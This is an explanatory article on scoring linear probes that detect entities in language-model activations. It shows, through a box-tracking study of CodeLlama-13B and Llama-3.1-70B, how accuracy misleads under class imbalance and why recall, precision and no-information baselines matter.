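# Accuracy, recall and precision for probes that detect entities in language models

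## What does a probe for entities measure?

Entity probes are small classifiers trained on a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a text. Researchers use them to find out which people, places or objects the activations carry information about. Almost every possible entity is absent from any given text, so a probe that always answers "absent" will be right most of the time. Researchers therefore measure not only accuracy, the share of right answers, but also recall, the share of the entities present that the probe detects, and precision, the share of the entities it reports that are present.

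Following a recipe, a chess game or a long conversation requires keeping track of what is where after each change. Kim and Schuster argued in *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (2023) that this ability is a prerequisite for understanding connected text. A model's written answers alone cannot show whether it keeps such a record internally, but probes offer a way to check. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), Tang, Zhao and colleagues trained probes on models that had processed short texts about objects in numbered boxes.

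### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Before a language model can process a text, a program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector that came in:

new vector = old vector + attention update + MLP update

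The attention part of a layer brings in information from other tokens. The MLP part (multi-layer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) transforms each token's vector on its own. Because each layer adds to the vector instead of overwriting it, the vector at any depth equals the starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and every token has one. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a shared channel that the parts of the model read from and write to.

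In models that produce text from left to right, attention reaches only backwards, so the third token's vector can draw on the first two tokens but not on later ones. Only the last token's vector can draw on the whole prompt, and the model computes the next word from it, which makes it a natural place to put a probe. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a paper on how models handle questions about cause and effect, places its probe there, as do Tang and colleagues.

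### The linear probe

A linear probe multiplies each number in the vector by a weight of its own, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and then adds a bias to get a score. If the score exceeds a threshold, usually zero, the output is "present"; otherwise it is "not present". For example, if there were only two activations, 3 and −1, with weights 0.5 and 1 and a bias of −0.2, the score would be 1.5 − 1 − 0.2 = 0.3. With a threshold of zero, the output would be "present".

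To train a probe, researchers run many texts through the language model, store the vector from each and attach the correct label. An optimiser then adjusts the probe's weights until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The language model's own weights do not change. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. That work used image classifiers, but a probe for a language model also has its own adjustable weights and must not influence the model it measures.

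Linear probes are deliberately simple. A more complex classifier might compute the answer itself from scattered clues, and its success would then reveal little about how the model had organised the information. A weighted sum is much less able to do this. A linear probe for the apple therefore measures whether a weighted sum of the activations can separate texts in which the apple is present from texts in which it is not.

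As Barez and colleagues stress, a successful probe shows that the information can be decoded from the activations, but not whether the model uses it. The information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers. The probe may also have learned to detect something that tends to accompany the property. This is a concern for entities because the text has to mention an object before it can place it in a box, so a probe that seems to detect the object's location might only be detecting a trace of its name. A failed probe is also ambiguous, because the model may hold the information in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

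### The box task

Kim and Schuster designed the box task to rule out some shortcuts. In ordinary text, eggs often end up in bowls, so a model may guess that they are in a bowl without following the recipe. Kim and Schuster therefore generated their texts with a program that assigns objects to boxes at random. They used seven boxes, 100 nouns for things that could plausibly fit in a box, and at most three objects in a box at once. Each text describes the initial contents of the boxes, then up to 12 changes, and ends with an unfinished sentence about one box, which the model has to complete.

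Tang and colleagues keep the seven boxes and the 100 possible objects, whose names are each a single token for the models they study. They change the wording so the object comes before its box ("The apple is in Box 0"). In the older wording, the initial description had the same form as the final query, so a model could sometimes succeed by repeating whatever had followed the same words earlier.

Three operations change the contents of the boxes. PUT places a new object in a box. REMOVE takes an object out of a box, leaving it in no box. MOVE transfers an object from one box to another.

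Tang and colleagues explain their set-up with an example in which the apple starts in Box 0, the peach in Box 1, and the clock and the jar in Box 2. Boxes 3 to 6 hold a television, a brain, a book and a pin. Three operations then put the watch into Box 1, remove the jar from Box 2, and move the apple from Box 0 to Box 1.

| Box | Initial contents | Final contents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | apple | empty |
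| 1 | peach | peach, watch, apple |
| 2 | clock, jar | clock |
| 3 | television | television |
| 4 | brain | brain |
| 5 | book | book |
| 6 | pin | pin |

The text stops after the word "the" in a sentence about the contents of Box 1. A complete answer includes the peach, the watch and the apple, in any order.

### Global, local and mention probes

A model could arrive at that answer in at least two ways. It could update a record of all seven boxes as it reads, then look up Box 1 at the end. Or it could keep no such record and collect the contents of Box 1 only once the query identifies the box. The residual stream of the final "the" might contain the location of every object in the first case, but in the second it should contain the contents of Box 1 and little about the other boxes.

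Tang and colleagues built two sets of probes to tell these accounts apart, and a third set as a check. Each set has a separate probe for each layer, which takes the residual stream at the final "the" as input. They also tried other tokens in the query and the full stop before it, but "the" gave the best results.

The 100 global probes, one per object, cover the whole world that the text describes. Each has eight possible outputs, which are the seven boxes and "not present", meaning in no box. In the example, eight objects are in boxes. The correct label for the other 92, which are the jar and the 91 objects that never occur in the text, is "not present".

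Each of the 100 local probes predicts only whether its object is in the queried box. If Box 1 is queried, the correct label is "present" for the peach, the watch and the apple, and "not present" for the other 97 objects, including the clock, which is in Box 2.

There are also 100 mention probes with two outputs each. Their label depends only on whether the object's name occurs anywhere in the text, regardless of boxes. Nine names occur, including the jar's, and 91 do not. If the mention probes had failed too, a failure of the global probes would have meant little, because a linear probe would have been unable to read even basic information about the text at that token.

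These four objects show how the labels differ. The hat in the last row stands for any object that the text never names.

| Object | Global label | Local label (Box 1) | Mention label |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple | Box 1 | present | mentioned |
| clock | Box 2 | not present | mentioned |
| jar | not present | not present | mentioned |
| hat | not present | not present | not mentioned |
| Split over all 100 objects | 8 located, 92 not present | 3 present, 97 not present | 9 mentioned, 91 not mentioned |

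Tang and colleagues favoured the second account because the local probes scored far higher than the global ones, even on "non-trivial" accuracy, which counts only mentioned objects. How strongly that comparison supports their view depends on what the scores measure.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

A single local probe applied to a single text has four possible outcomes, because the object is either in the queried box or not, and the output is either "present" or "not present". Box 1 contains the peach and the watch but not the clock or the television. For that box, "present" from the peach probe is a hit, "not present" from the watch probe is a miss, "present" from the clock probe is a false alarm, and "not present" from the television probe is a correct rejection. Many papers call these outcomes true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives, in that order.

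A global probe can also correctly detect that the clock is present but wrongly place it in Box 4. Accuracy counts this the same as any other wrong answer. The four outcomes fit local and mention probes without this complication.

An invented case makes the arithmetic concrete. Suppose a researcher tests 100 local probes on ten texts, and in each text the queried box holds three objects. That gives 1,000 decisions, which might fall out like this:

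| | Output "present" | Output "not present" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object in the box | 20 hits | 10 misses | 30 |
| Object not in the box | 30 false alarms | 940 correct rejections | 970 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Prevalence, also called the base rate, is the share of decisions whose true label is "present". Here it is 30 out of 1,000, or 3%. It depends on the texts and on which objects the researcher chooses to score, and the probes have no effect on it. (Some authors use the word for the count, 30, instead of the share.)

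Accuracy is the number of correct decisions (hits plus correct rejections) divided by the total. The probes in the invented example get 960 of 1,000 decisions right, or 96%.

Recall is hits divided by the sum of hits and misses. The probes found 20 of the 30 objects in the box, so their recall is 67%.

Precision is the number of hits divided by the total number of hits and false alarms. The probes output "present" 50 times and were right 20 of those times, so their precision was 40%. If a set of probes never outputs "present", its precision is undefined because the divisor is zero.

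Recall and precision are easy to confuse because both have the number of hits as their numerator. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) explains them as estimates of two probabilities. Recall estimates the probability that the probe outputs "present" when the object is there, while precision estimates the probability that the object is there when the probe outputs "present". Recall matters to someone worried about missed objects, and precision matters to someone who has to act on the probe's reports. In the invented case, the probes find two thirds of the objects, but more than half of their "present" reports are wrong.

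Neither measure makes any use of the 940 correct rejections, whereas accuracy consists almost entirely of them. Opitz notes that accuracy is strictly tied to how common each class is in the data at hand, and one can write the tie out:

accuracy = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × rejection rate

The rejection rate is the share of absent objects for which the probes output "not present", here 940 out of 970, or about 97%. At a prevalence of 3%, recall has a weight of only 0.03 in accuracy. If the invented probes missed all 20 of the objects they now detect and nothing else changed, recall would drop from 67% to zero, but accuracy would only drop from 96% to 94%.

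## What is non-trivial accuracy, and how well can a probe score while knowing nothing?

The extreme case is a rule that labels every object "not present", whatever the activations are. For Box 1 in the example, this always-absent rule is wrong about the peach, the watch and the apple and right about the other 97 objects, so its raw accuracy (the share of correct answers over all 100 possible objects) is 97%. It scores 99% on each box that holds one object and 100% on the empty Box 0. Across the seven boxes, eight of the 700 decisions have the true label "present", so the rule gets 692 right, or 98.9%.

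Perfect local probes would score 100%, only 1.1 percentage points more. Probes that found all eight objects but raised nine false alarms would score lower than the rule, even though they had plainly extracted information from the activations.

Researchers in other fields have long known about this problem. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) describes it for network security, where nearly all traffic is harmless. If about one connection in a thousand is an attack, a program that never raises an alarm is 99.9% accurate. An accuracy of 97% may look fine to a reader who does not know that attacks make up one case in a hundred, but a program that never raises an alarm would score 99%. Henning, Beluch and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Methods for Addressing Class Imbalance*, find the same pattern across language tasks, many of which have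 a large catch-all label for everything not of interest. "Not present" is such a label, and it covers both the jar and the hat.

### Scoring only the mentioned objects

Because "not present" dominates their labels, Tang and colleagues also report non-trivial accuracy, which counts only objects mentioned in the text. This changes which decisions are scored, but not the probes or their training. In the example, it excludes the 91 objects that the text never mentions and leaves nine.

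The filter removes the easiest decisions, but for a local probe most of the remaining answers are still "not present". When the query is about Box 1, six of the nine mentioned objects (the clock, jar, television, brain, book and pin) are elsewhere, so the always-absent rule is right about those six. For a box with one object, it is right about eight of nine.

| Queried box | Objects inside | Always-absent rule, all 100 objects | Always-absent rule, nine mentioned objects |
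|---|---|---|---|
| Box 0 | 0 | 100% | 9 of 9 (100%) |
| Box 1 | 3 | 97% | 6 of 9 (67%) |
| Each of Boxes 2 to 6 | 1 | 99% | 8 of 9 (89%) |
| All seven boxes together | 8 | 692 of 700 (98.9%) | 55 of 63 (87%) |

These percentages are calculated from the contents of the boxes in Tang and colleagues' example and don't come from their paper. In an appendix, Tang and colleagues warn that non-trivial accuracy can overestimate probes that always predict "not present", so they add recall and precision for some of their probes.

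The filter also excludes some false positives from the score. If the hat probe outputs "present" for a text without a hat, raw accuracy goes down but non-trivial accuracy does not change, because the hat is no longer scored.

### Why the baseline stays near 86%

The always-absent rule would score close to 87% on other examples like this one. Suppose every mentioned object is in exactly one of the seven boxes, and a researcher queries each box once for each object. Each object then produces seven decisions, one with the label "present" and six with "not present", so the always-absent rule gets six out of seven right, or 85.7%. This average is the same whether the objects are spread evenly or crowded into a few boxes.

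With removed objects and empty boxes, the calculation becomes:

always-absent baseline = 1 − (objects in boxes) / (mentioned objects × boxes queried)

In the example this is 1 − 8/(9 × 7), or 87%, as shown in the table. The baseline is above 85.7% because the jar is absent from all seven boxes, so the rule is correct about it every time.

Leaving out empty boxes lowers the baseline instead. The prompt ends in "contains the", which has no sensible continuation for an empty box, and Tang and colleagues exclude queries about empty boxes from most of their experiments. Without Box 0, the baseline in the example falls to 1 − 8/(9 × 6), or 85%.

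More operations strengthen both effects, which can roughly cancel out. For example, an invented text might mention 12 objects, three of which are later removed, and leave two of the seven boxes empty. The baseline is then 1 − 9/84, or 89%, over all seven boxes, and 1 − 9/60, or 85%, over the five that still hold something. The exact value for Tang and colleagues' texts depends on counts that they do not report, but the mid-eighties are a reasonable estimate.

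The number of boxes matters far more. With two boxes and no removals the baseline would be 50%, and with ten boxes it would be 90%. Counting only mentioned objects removes the imbalance from having 100 possible objects, but not the imbalance from having seven boxes.

### Coin flips and constant answers

Tang and colleagues obtained their main results with CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model that Meta trained further on program code. The local probes reached a non-trivial accuracy of nearly 0.9, against a chance level of about 0.5. The global probes stayed below 0.3, against a chance level of about 0.12. Chance is one divided by the number of possible answers, which is two for a local probe and eight for a global one.

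*Null/No Information Rate (NIR)* (Bicego and Mensi, 2023) describes two common ways to define the accuracy a classifier can reach without information. The first is the expected accuracy of a classifier that picks each of C classes with equal probability, which is 1/C. The second, the no-information rate, is the accuracy of a classifier that always predicts the most common class. That class is chosen from the training data and scored on the test data, so the test labels can't influence the choice.

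The always-absent rule is the second kind of classifier. One might wonder whether some cleverer blind strategy, such as answering "present" now and then, could beat it. van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *The Dutch Draw*, answer this for a whole family of blind classifiers, which mark a randomly chosen share of the cases as positive. Write π for the prevalence and θ for the share of cases that the classifier marks "present". It gets a share θ of the present objects right and a share 1 − θ of the absent ones, so its expected accuracy is

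(1 − θ)(1 − π) + θπ = (1 − π) − θ(1 − 2π)

If fewer than half of the labels are "present", 1 − 2π is positive, so answering "present" more often lowers the expected accuracy. The best choice is then θ = 0, the always-absent rule. If more than half of the labels are "present", it is best to answer "present" every time. The best expected accuracy for a blind classifier is therefore the larger of π and 1 − π.

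For the 63 decisions in the example, where π is 8/63, four blind strategies compare as follows.

| Strategy | Share of "present" answers | Expected non-trivial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always "not present" | 0% | 87% |
| "Present" at random, as often as the true labels | 13% | 78% |
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% |
| Always "present" | 100% | 13% |

A coin flip has 50% accuracy at any prevalence, because it gets half of the present objects and half of the absent objects right. It is a poor blind strategy when one label is much more common than the other.

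The local probes look much better against a baseline of 50% than against one of 86%. An appendix gives their non-trivial accuracy more exactly as 89%, which is 78% of the way from 50% to a perfect score but less than a quarter of the way from 86%. If the true baseline for the test texts were a few points higher than 86%, the probes would have no advantage over it.

Bicego and Mensi also describe a statistical test that makes the difference visible. If a classifier gets t of m decisions right, and p is the accuracy of the baseline, the test computes the probability that m independent decisions, each correct with probability p, would produce t or more correct answers:

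p-value = Σ C(m, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᵐ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from t to m

Here C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the m decisions. Suppose a probe gets 89 of 100 decisions right. The p-value is far below one in a trillion if the baseline is a coin flip, but about 0.22 if the baseline is a constant answer that is right six times in seven, so luck could easily explain the probe's lead over the constant answer.

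With 890 correct answers out of 1,000, the second p-value drops below 0.002. Tang and colleagues worked with subsets of about 5,000 texts that each mention at least seven objects, so sampling error is probably a minor concern. The test would overstate the certainty somewhat, because decisions about the same text are not independent. But even a small p-value would only show that the three-point gap is real, not that it is large.

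### When a coin flip is the right comparison

If both labels are equally common, a coin flip and the best constant answer both score 50%, so either can serve as the baseline. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), which used linear probes to detect invented details in references written by language models, discarded examples until positive and negative cases were equally common in both the training and test data. The right baseline for its probes is therefore 50%.

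The coin flip can also be defended as a baseline for the box experiment, where the test labels are not balanced. Tang and colleagues trained their probes with class weights, which weight errors on each label in inverse proportion to its frequency, so "present" and "not present" carry equal total weight over the training set. If the activations held no information, a probe would gain nothing in training by favouring "not present", and it could give either answer. The coin flip therefore roughly describes how a failed probe would behave in this experiment, but a probe's accuracy alone counts as evidence only if it exceeds the score of the constant answer.

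For the same reason, a probe can score below the constant answer and still have found something in the activations. One probe in *PRISM* (2026), a paper on changing the activations of language models that call external tools, has an accuracy of 93.83%, while always giving the most frequent answer would score 99.92%. Yet the average of its recall on the two classes is 96.91%. These numbers fit a probe that catches every case of the very rare class and raises a false alarm on about 6% of the others. van de Bijl and colleagues call it a major warning sign when a model does worse than their baseline, but that warning would be misleading here.

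In the box experiment, Tang and colleagues trained local probes on the box number in the query instead of the final "the". These probes had a non-trivial accuracy of 77%, well above a coin flip but well below the estimated 86% for always giving the same answer, so they must have output "present" for many objects that were not in the box. We can't tell from accuracy alone how many of the objects in the box the probes found, so the recall and precision that Tang and colleagues report for them matter.

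A plot of probe accuracy can easily show the baseline a probe would reach by always giving the most common answer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) plots the accuracy of five kinds of probe at every layer of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and marks the baseline for each kind with a dotted line. The baselines differ because the proportions of the labels differ between the five kinds. The paper adds that, for one of its targets, even the margin over the baseline overstates the evidence, because simple features of the prompt predict part of the answer.

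### One filter, three kinds of probe

Tang and colleagues apply the same restriction to mentioned objects throughout, but the remaining labels depend on the kind of probe. The next table shows how a rule that always answers "not present" (or "not mentioned" for mention probes) scores in the example.

| Probe | Score over all 100 objects | Score over the nine mentioned objects |
|---|---|---|
| Global | 92% | 11% |
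| Local, over all seven boxes | 98.9% | 87% |
| Mention | 91% | 0% |

For global probes, the filter works as intended. "Not present" is the correct global label for only one of the nine mentioned objects, the jar, so always answering "not present" scores 1 out of 9, or 11%. Always naming the same box scores an average of 8 out of 63, or 13%, over the seven boxes. Both scores are close to the chance level of 0.12 in this text.

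The baseline may be too low for texts with many operations. Tang and colleagues draw the three operations with equal probability, so a text with 12 operations contains about four REMOVE phrases. If the text names 13 objects and each REMOVE phrase takes out one, "not present" is correct for four of the 13, or 31%. The global probes' accuracy stays below 0.3 at every layer, so a baseline that high would make them look worse. The finding that they largely fail would still hold.

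For local probes, the filter leaves the lopsided set described earlier, so global and local scores have very different floors. The comparison between these scores is the main evidence that the model collects the contents of a box only once the query names it. In the example, the same uninformative rule scores 11% by the global measure and 87% by the local one, a difference of 76 points, compared with about 60 points between the real probes.

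Random guesses score much higher when global answers are converted into local ones. In a text with seven boxes where nobody removes anything, a global probe that names a box at random for each mentioned object is right one time in seven, or 14%. The same guesses score 76% if they are used only to decide whether the object is in the queried box, because that question is easier. The answer is a correct yes in 1/7 × 1/7 of the cases and a correct no in 6/7 × 6/7, which adds up to 37/49. To compare the two kinds of probe fairly, a researcher could convert the global answers and score both kinds on the same yes-or-no decisions.

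The local probes may still read something from the activations, but the height of their accuracy curve is weak evidence that they do. The case for local information has to be based on how many of the objects in the queried box the probes find.

For mention probes, the filter removes every unmentioned object, so a rule that always answers "mentioned" scores 100%. False alarms are also impossible, so accuracy on this set is the same as recall.

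It therefore matters which accuracy the paper shows for each kind of probe. Tang and colleagues plot all three kinds in one figure, layer by layer. The caption uses non-trivial accuracy for the global probes, and the 89% in the appendix shows that the local probes' value near 0.9 is non-trivial accuracy too. The main text describes the mention probes' accuracy only as high. If this is raw accuracy, a probe has to beat about 91%, the share of objects that the example text never names. If it is non-trivial accuracy, no probe can beat a constant answer. The mention probes are meant to show that a linear probe can read basic facts about the text at the final "the". Only raw accuracy clearly above that 91% baseline, or recall together with precision, would establish this.

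### The remove-tag probe

In a later experiment, Tang and colleagues restricted the count more effectively. They were studying how a model processes REMOVE, and they suspected that it marks the object while reading the phrase. This mark, which they call a remove tag, would later make the object less likely to appear in the answer.

To look for it, they trained 700 probes, one for each object-box pair. Each probe has three possible outputs: the object does not exist in that box, it exists there, or the text has removed it from there. The input is the residual stream at the object's name or the box number, in each phrase of the initial description and each operation.

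With 700 pairs, the labels are severely imbalanced. By the end of "Remove the jar from Box 2", the example text has mentioned nine pairs. Even if all nine had some other label, always answering "does not exist" would be right for 691 of the 700 pairs, or 98.7%. Tang and colleagues call the average over all probes trivially high and concentrate on the pair in the current phrase, which here is the jar and Box 2. As a check, they also plot an average over all seven boxes for the current object. For the jar, six of those seven pairs have the label "does not exist", so always giving that answer scores 86%.

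For the pair in the current phrase, "does not exist" is never correct. A PUT phrase makes the label "exists", and a REMOVE phrase makes it "removed". A MOVE phrase names two pairs. After "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1", the apple is "removed" for Box 0 and "exists" for Box 1. If the three operations are equally common and count equally, always answering "exists" is right for every PUT, for half of the MOVE pairs and for no REMOVE, which comes to 1/3 + 1/6, or one half. "Removed" scores the same. So the best constant answer scores 50%, and an accuracy well above that is informative. (If the initial description counts as well, the floor rises, because all of its pairs have the label "exists". In the example, that answer would be right for ten of 12 pairs.)

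For the larger model Llama-3.1-70B, the probes at the object's name reached at most about 0.84. Tang and colleagues argue that no probe at this token could do better. When the model reads "apple" in a MOVE phrase, neither box number has appeared yet, so the probe has to guess between "removed" and "exists" and is wrong half the time. MOVE makes up a third of all operations, so the unavoidable error is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, which limits accuracy to about 83%. The results for CodeLlama-13B support this explanation, since the probes at the object's name became almost perfect once Tang and colleagues left out the MOVE phrases.

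The 83% ceiling assumes that the model relies on the current phrase alone. The description has already placed the apple in Box 0, and the model can attend to that earlier text when it reaches the second "apple". A model that looked up the apple's location at this point could in principle determine that the apple is leaving Box 0. The probes' accuracy stops at the ceiling, which fits the view that the model does not keep a running record of where everything is.

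Tang and colleagues tested that view more directly with a version of these probes whose labels accumulate. At "Remove the banana from Box 2", the probe should still detect that an earlier phrase removed the apple from Box 1. Over all the pairs named so far in the text, accuracy was close to 0.33, the level of random guessing among three labels. At the REMOVE phrase in the main example, eight of the nine named pairs have the label "exists", so always answering "exists" would have scored 89%. But these probes were also trained with class weights, which remove the advantage of the most common label, so accuracy near 0.33 is about what we would expect if the activations held no cumulative record.

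## What did recall and precision reveal in the box experiment?

The low score of the global probes suggests that the model has no record of all seven boxes at the final "the". But each time an operation names a box, the model might still work out what that box now holds and store the result at that point in the text. When the query names Box 1, the model would then only have to look up the latest phrase about Box 1. The global probes would fail in this case because no single vector would describe all the boxes, even though the model had worked out their contents before the query. Tang and colleagues test this possibility in an appendix with what they call incremental probes.

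### The incremental probes

An incremental probe reads the residual stream at a box number inside an operation phrase, such as the "1" in "Put the watch into Box 1". As with the local probes, there is one for each of the 100 objects, but the correct label depends on everything the box holds after the operation, including objects put there by earlier phrases. The box number always comes after the operation and the object in the phrase, so its vector can contain all the information needed to determine the label.

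The three operations in the example give four places to read.

| Operation phrase | Box number read | Objects with the label "present" |
|---|---|---|
| Put the watch into Box 1 | 1 | peach, watch |
| Remove the jar from Box 2 | 2 | clock |
| Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1 | 0 | none |
| Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1 | 1 | peach, watch, apple |

The probes test whether the model carries entities over from the initial description. In the first row, for example, the phrase about the watch does not mention the peach, so a probe should detect the peach there only if the model has carried it over.

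Tang and colleagues trained incremental probes on CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B. They used only the last layer, because the local probes at the final "the" had scored best near the end of the network. For comparison, they report results for two sets of local probes on CodeLlama-13B that read the query itself, one at its box number and one at the final "the". Only the word "contains" separates these two tokens.

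### Four probes, three scores

Tang and colleagues report recall and precision alongside non-trivial accuracy to catch probes that score well by mostly answering "not present". They compute recall and precision for the present class, aggregated across all objects. The last column of the table is calculated from the two columns before it and does not appear in their paper.

| Probe | Non-trivial accuracy | Recall | Precision | F1 |
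|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental, CodeLlama-13B | 88% | 29% | 13% | 0.18 |
| Incremental, Llama-3.1-70B | 85% | 51% | 15% | 0.23 |
| Local at the query's box number, CodeLlama-13B | 77% | 36% | 9% | 0.14 |
| Local at the final "the", CodeLlama-13B | 89% | 63% | 57% | 0.60 |

F1 combines recall and precision into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

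For the first row this gives 2 × 0.13 × 0.29 / 0.42 = 0.18. The harmonic mean lies closer to the smaller of the two values, so a probe cannot make up for terrible precision with excellent recall. A probe that calls every object present has a recall of 100%. If its precision is 1%, the ordinary average of the two is about 50%, but F1 is only 0.02. The same score can be written in counts:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

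This formula leaves out correct rejections, which Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020), in *F*, call a distinguishing characteristic of the measure. They consider the measure appropriate where correct rejections are numerous and of no interest, as in fraud detection, but less so in medical diagnosis, where recognising healthy people also matters. A probe's correct rejections resemble those in fraud detection, because we learn little from finding that the hat is not in Box 1.

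The first and last rows differ by only one percentage point in accuracy, but the probes at the final "the" have more than twice the recall and more than four times the precision. Based on accuracy alone, the box numbers in the operation phrases would seem to hold a box's contents almost as well as the final "the" does. That would have been evidence for a running record, the opposite of what Tang and colleagues concluded.

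Accuracy also ranks the two models questionably. The incremental probes on Llama-3.1-70B are three points less accurate than those on CodeLlama-13B but have higher recall and precision.

### The same results as counts

Percentages with different denominators are hard to compare, so it helps to convert each row into counts for 1,000 present objects. Recall gives the hits directly, and the remaining objects are misses. The false alarms follow from precision:

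false alarms = hits × (1 − precision) / precision

For the incremental probes on CodeLlama-13B, this is 290 × 0.87 / 0.13, or about 1,940.

| Probe | Hits | Misses | False alarms | False alarms per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental, CodeLlama-13B | 290 | 710 | 1,940 | 6.7 |
| Incremental, Llama-3.1-70B | 510 | 490 | 2,890 | 5.7 |
| Local at the query's box number, CodeLlama-13B | 360 | 640 | 3,640 | 10.1 |
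| Local at the final "the", CodeLlama-13B | 630 | 370 | 475 | 0.75 |

The false alarm counts are approximate because the published percentages are rounded. A precision of 9% could be anything from 8.5% to 9.5%, so the count of 3,640 could be off by about 200 in either direction.

Using the incremental probes on CodeLlama-13B to list a box's contents would produce nearly seven wrong objects for every right one and still miss most of the contents. The probes at the final "the" would produce more right objects than wrong ones but miss more than a third of the contents.

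The counts also explain the odd order of the two models. The probes on Llama-3.1-70B output "present" about 3,400 times, compared with 2,230 times for those on CodeLlama-13B. They get 220 more hits but also 950 more false alarms. Accuracy weights every error equally, so it is lower for the Llama-3.1-70B probes.

Some of the errors at the final "the" may come from the language model rather than the probes. The labels describe the true contents of the box, whatever the model would have answered, so a probe that read the model perfectly would still produce misses and false alarms when the model was mistaken. CodeLlama-13B is poor at this task. In the same prompt format, with empty boxes excluded, it names the exact contents in only 2% to 29% of cases, depending on how many operations affect the queried box.

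### Why accuracy barely registers the difference

For every 1,000 objects present, the incremental probes on CodeLlama-13B make 2,650 errors. The probes at the final "the" make 845, about a third as many. Accuracy depends on these errors as a share of all scored decisions, most of which are correct rejections.

In the example text, the six non-empty boxes hold eight objects. Checking each box for all 100 objects takes 600 decisions, and only eight of them have the label "present". At that rate, 1,000 present objects would come with 75,000 decisions. Accuracy would then be 96.5% with 2,650 errors and 98.9% with 845, so a threefold difference in errors would change accuracy by only 2.4 points.

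Non-trivial accuracy excludes most of the easy rejections, so the gap should widen, but the published scores are only one point apart. Many of the false alarms may be for objects that the text never names, which would lower precision without affecting non-trivial accuracy. However, the appendix is not entirely clear about which objects each score includes.

Accuracy also doesn't distinguish misses from false alarms. For example, a probe that is 88% accurate on 7,000 decisions about mentioned objects, 1,000 of them with the label "present", makes 840 errors. If all of them are misses, the probe detects only 160 of the 1,000 "present" cases, so its recall is 16%, but its precision is 100% because every report is correct. If all of them are false alarms, its recall is 100%, but its precision is 54% because almost half of its reports are wrong.

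### When does the model gather the contents of a box?

Tang and colleagues infer from the four rows that local state information "is aggregated only after the query phrase". The final "the" is part of the query, so the claim is best read as "only after the box is mentioned in the query".

The comparison within the query supports this most directly. Both sets of local probes concern the same model and the same question, what the queried box holds. Between the box number and "the", recall rises from 36% to 63% and precision from 9% to 57%. Accuracy also rises, from 77% to 89%, but a probe that always answers "not present" would score close to 89%. The probes at "the" can't be doing this, because such a probe would have a recall of zero.

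The model may already have located the box's contents at the query's box number, despite the low scores there, and the later jump in the scores would then mark the point where it retrieves their names. Tang and colleagues also traced which attention heads (the separate units that make up a layer's attention part) the model uses to answer, in texts with a single PUT phrase. In the middle layers, some heads at the query's box number attend to the earlier mention of the same box and pass on the text position of the object that belongs to it, but not the object's identity. Heads at the final "the" then use that position to find the object and make its name more likely as the next word. A probe for the apple cannot use the position, since the apple may be the first object in one text and the ninth in another.

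The evidence from the incremental probes is weaker, mainly because they read only the last layer. The word after the final "the" is the name of an object, so object probes unsurprisingly do best there near the end of the network. After a box number in an operation phrase, the next token is usually a full stop. The box's contents are of little use for predicting that token, so the last layer may not represent them even if earlier layers did. The remove-tag probes, which detect what the current phrase does to an object, had their strongest signal at these same box numbers, around layers 5 to 10.

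It is hard to say how much probing a different layer would change the results. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou et al., 2026) compared probing locations in nine language models. Moving from the final layer to 60% of the network's depth, while still reading the residual stream, raised average accuracy for eight of the nine, by at most 1.3 points. The tasks were text classification, with the vectors averaged over all tokens, so these small gains may not carry over to a single box number.

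Another result makes a hidden record less likely. The remove-tag probes with cumulative labels scored near random guessing, even though they also read the box numbers and covered the earlier layers. Their task was harder, however, because they had to identify every object-box pair named so far, not just the contents of one box.

CodeLlama-13B's recall of 29% is close to what perfect probes would achieve if the vector held nothing beyond the current phrase. In the example, six labels are "present" across the four places where the incremental probes read, and only two of them belong to an object named in the current phrase (the watch in the first phrase and the apple in the last). Perfect probes would therefore find two of six, or 33%. However, the low precision shows that CodeLlama-13B's probes do not pick out even those objects cleanly. The recall of 51% for Llama-3.1-70B is higher, which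 could mean that the larger model carries over some contents from earlier phrases, or simply that its probes output "present" more often. The appendix gives no recall or precision for Llama-3.1-70B at the final "the", so the contrast that supports the inference is available only for CodeLlama-13B.

### What the global probes contribute

The claim that the model keeps no record of the whole world depends much less on the appendix. It rests on the global probes, whose non-trivial accuracy stays below 0.3 at every layer, against a chance level of about 0.12. Information about the queried box alone could produce such a score, so consistently beating chance doesn't show that the model keeps even a partial record of the whole world.

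Suppose a global probe could read the contents of the queried box perfectly and knew nothing about the others. It could name the queried box for every object inside it and one fixed box, say Box 3, for every other mentioned object. If the objects are spread evenly over seven boxes and no phrase removes any, it is right in

1/7 + 6/7 × 1/7 = 13/49

of the cases, or 27%. The real local probes are far from perfect, so the real contribution would be smaller. But a score between 0.12 and 0.3 does not require any record of the other six boxes.

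The global probes provide little evidence about timing, however, because they read the final "the", after the query has already named the box. Probing the full stop before the query gave no better results, which is evidence against a complete record in that one vector. Separate pieces of the information could still be spread over many earlier tokens.

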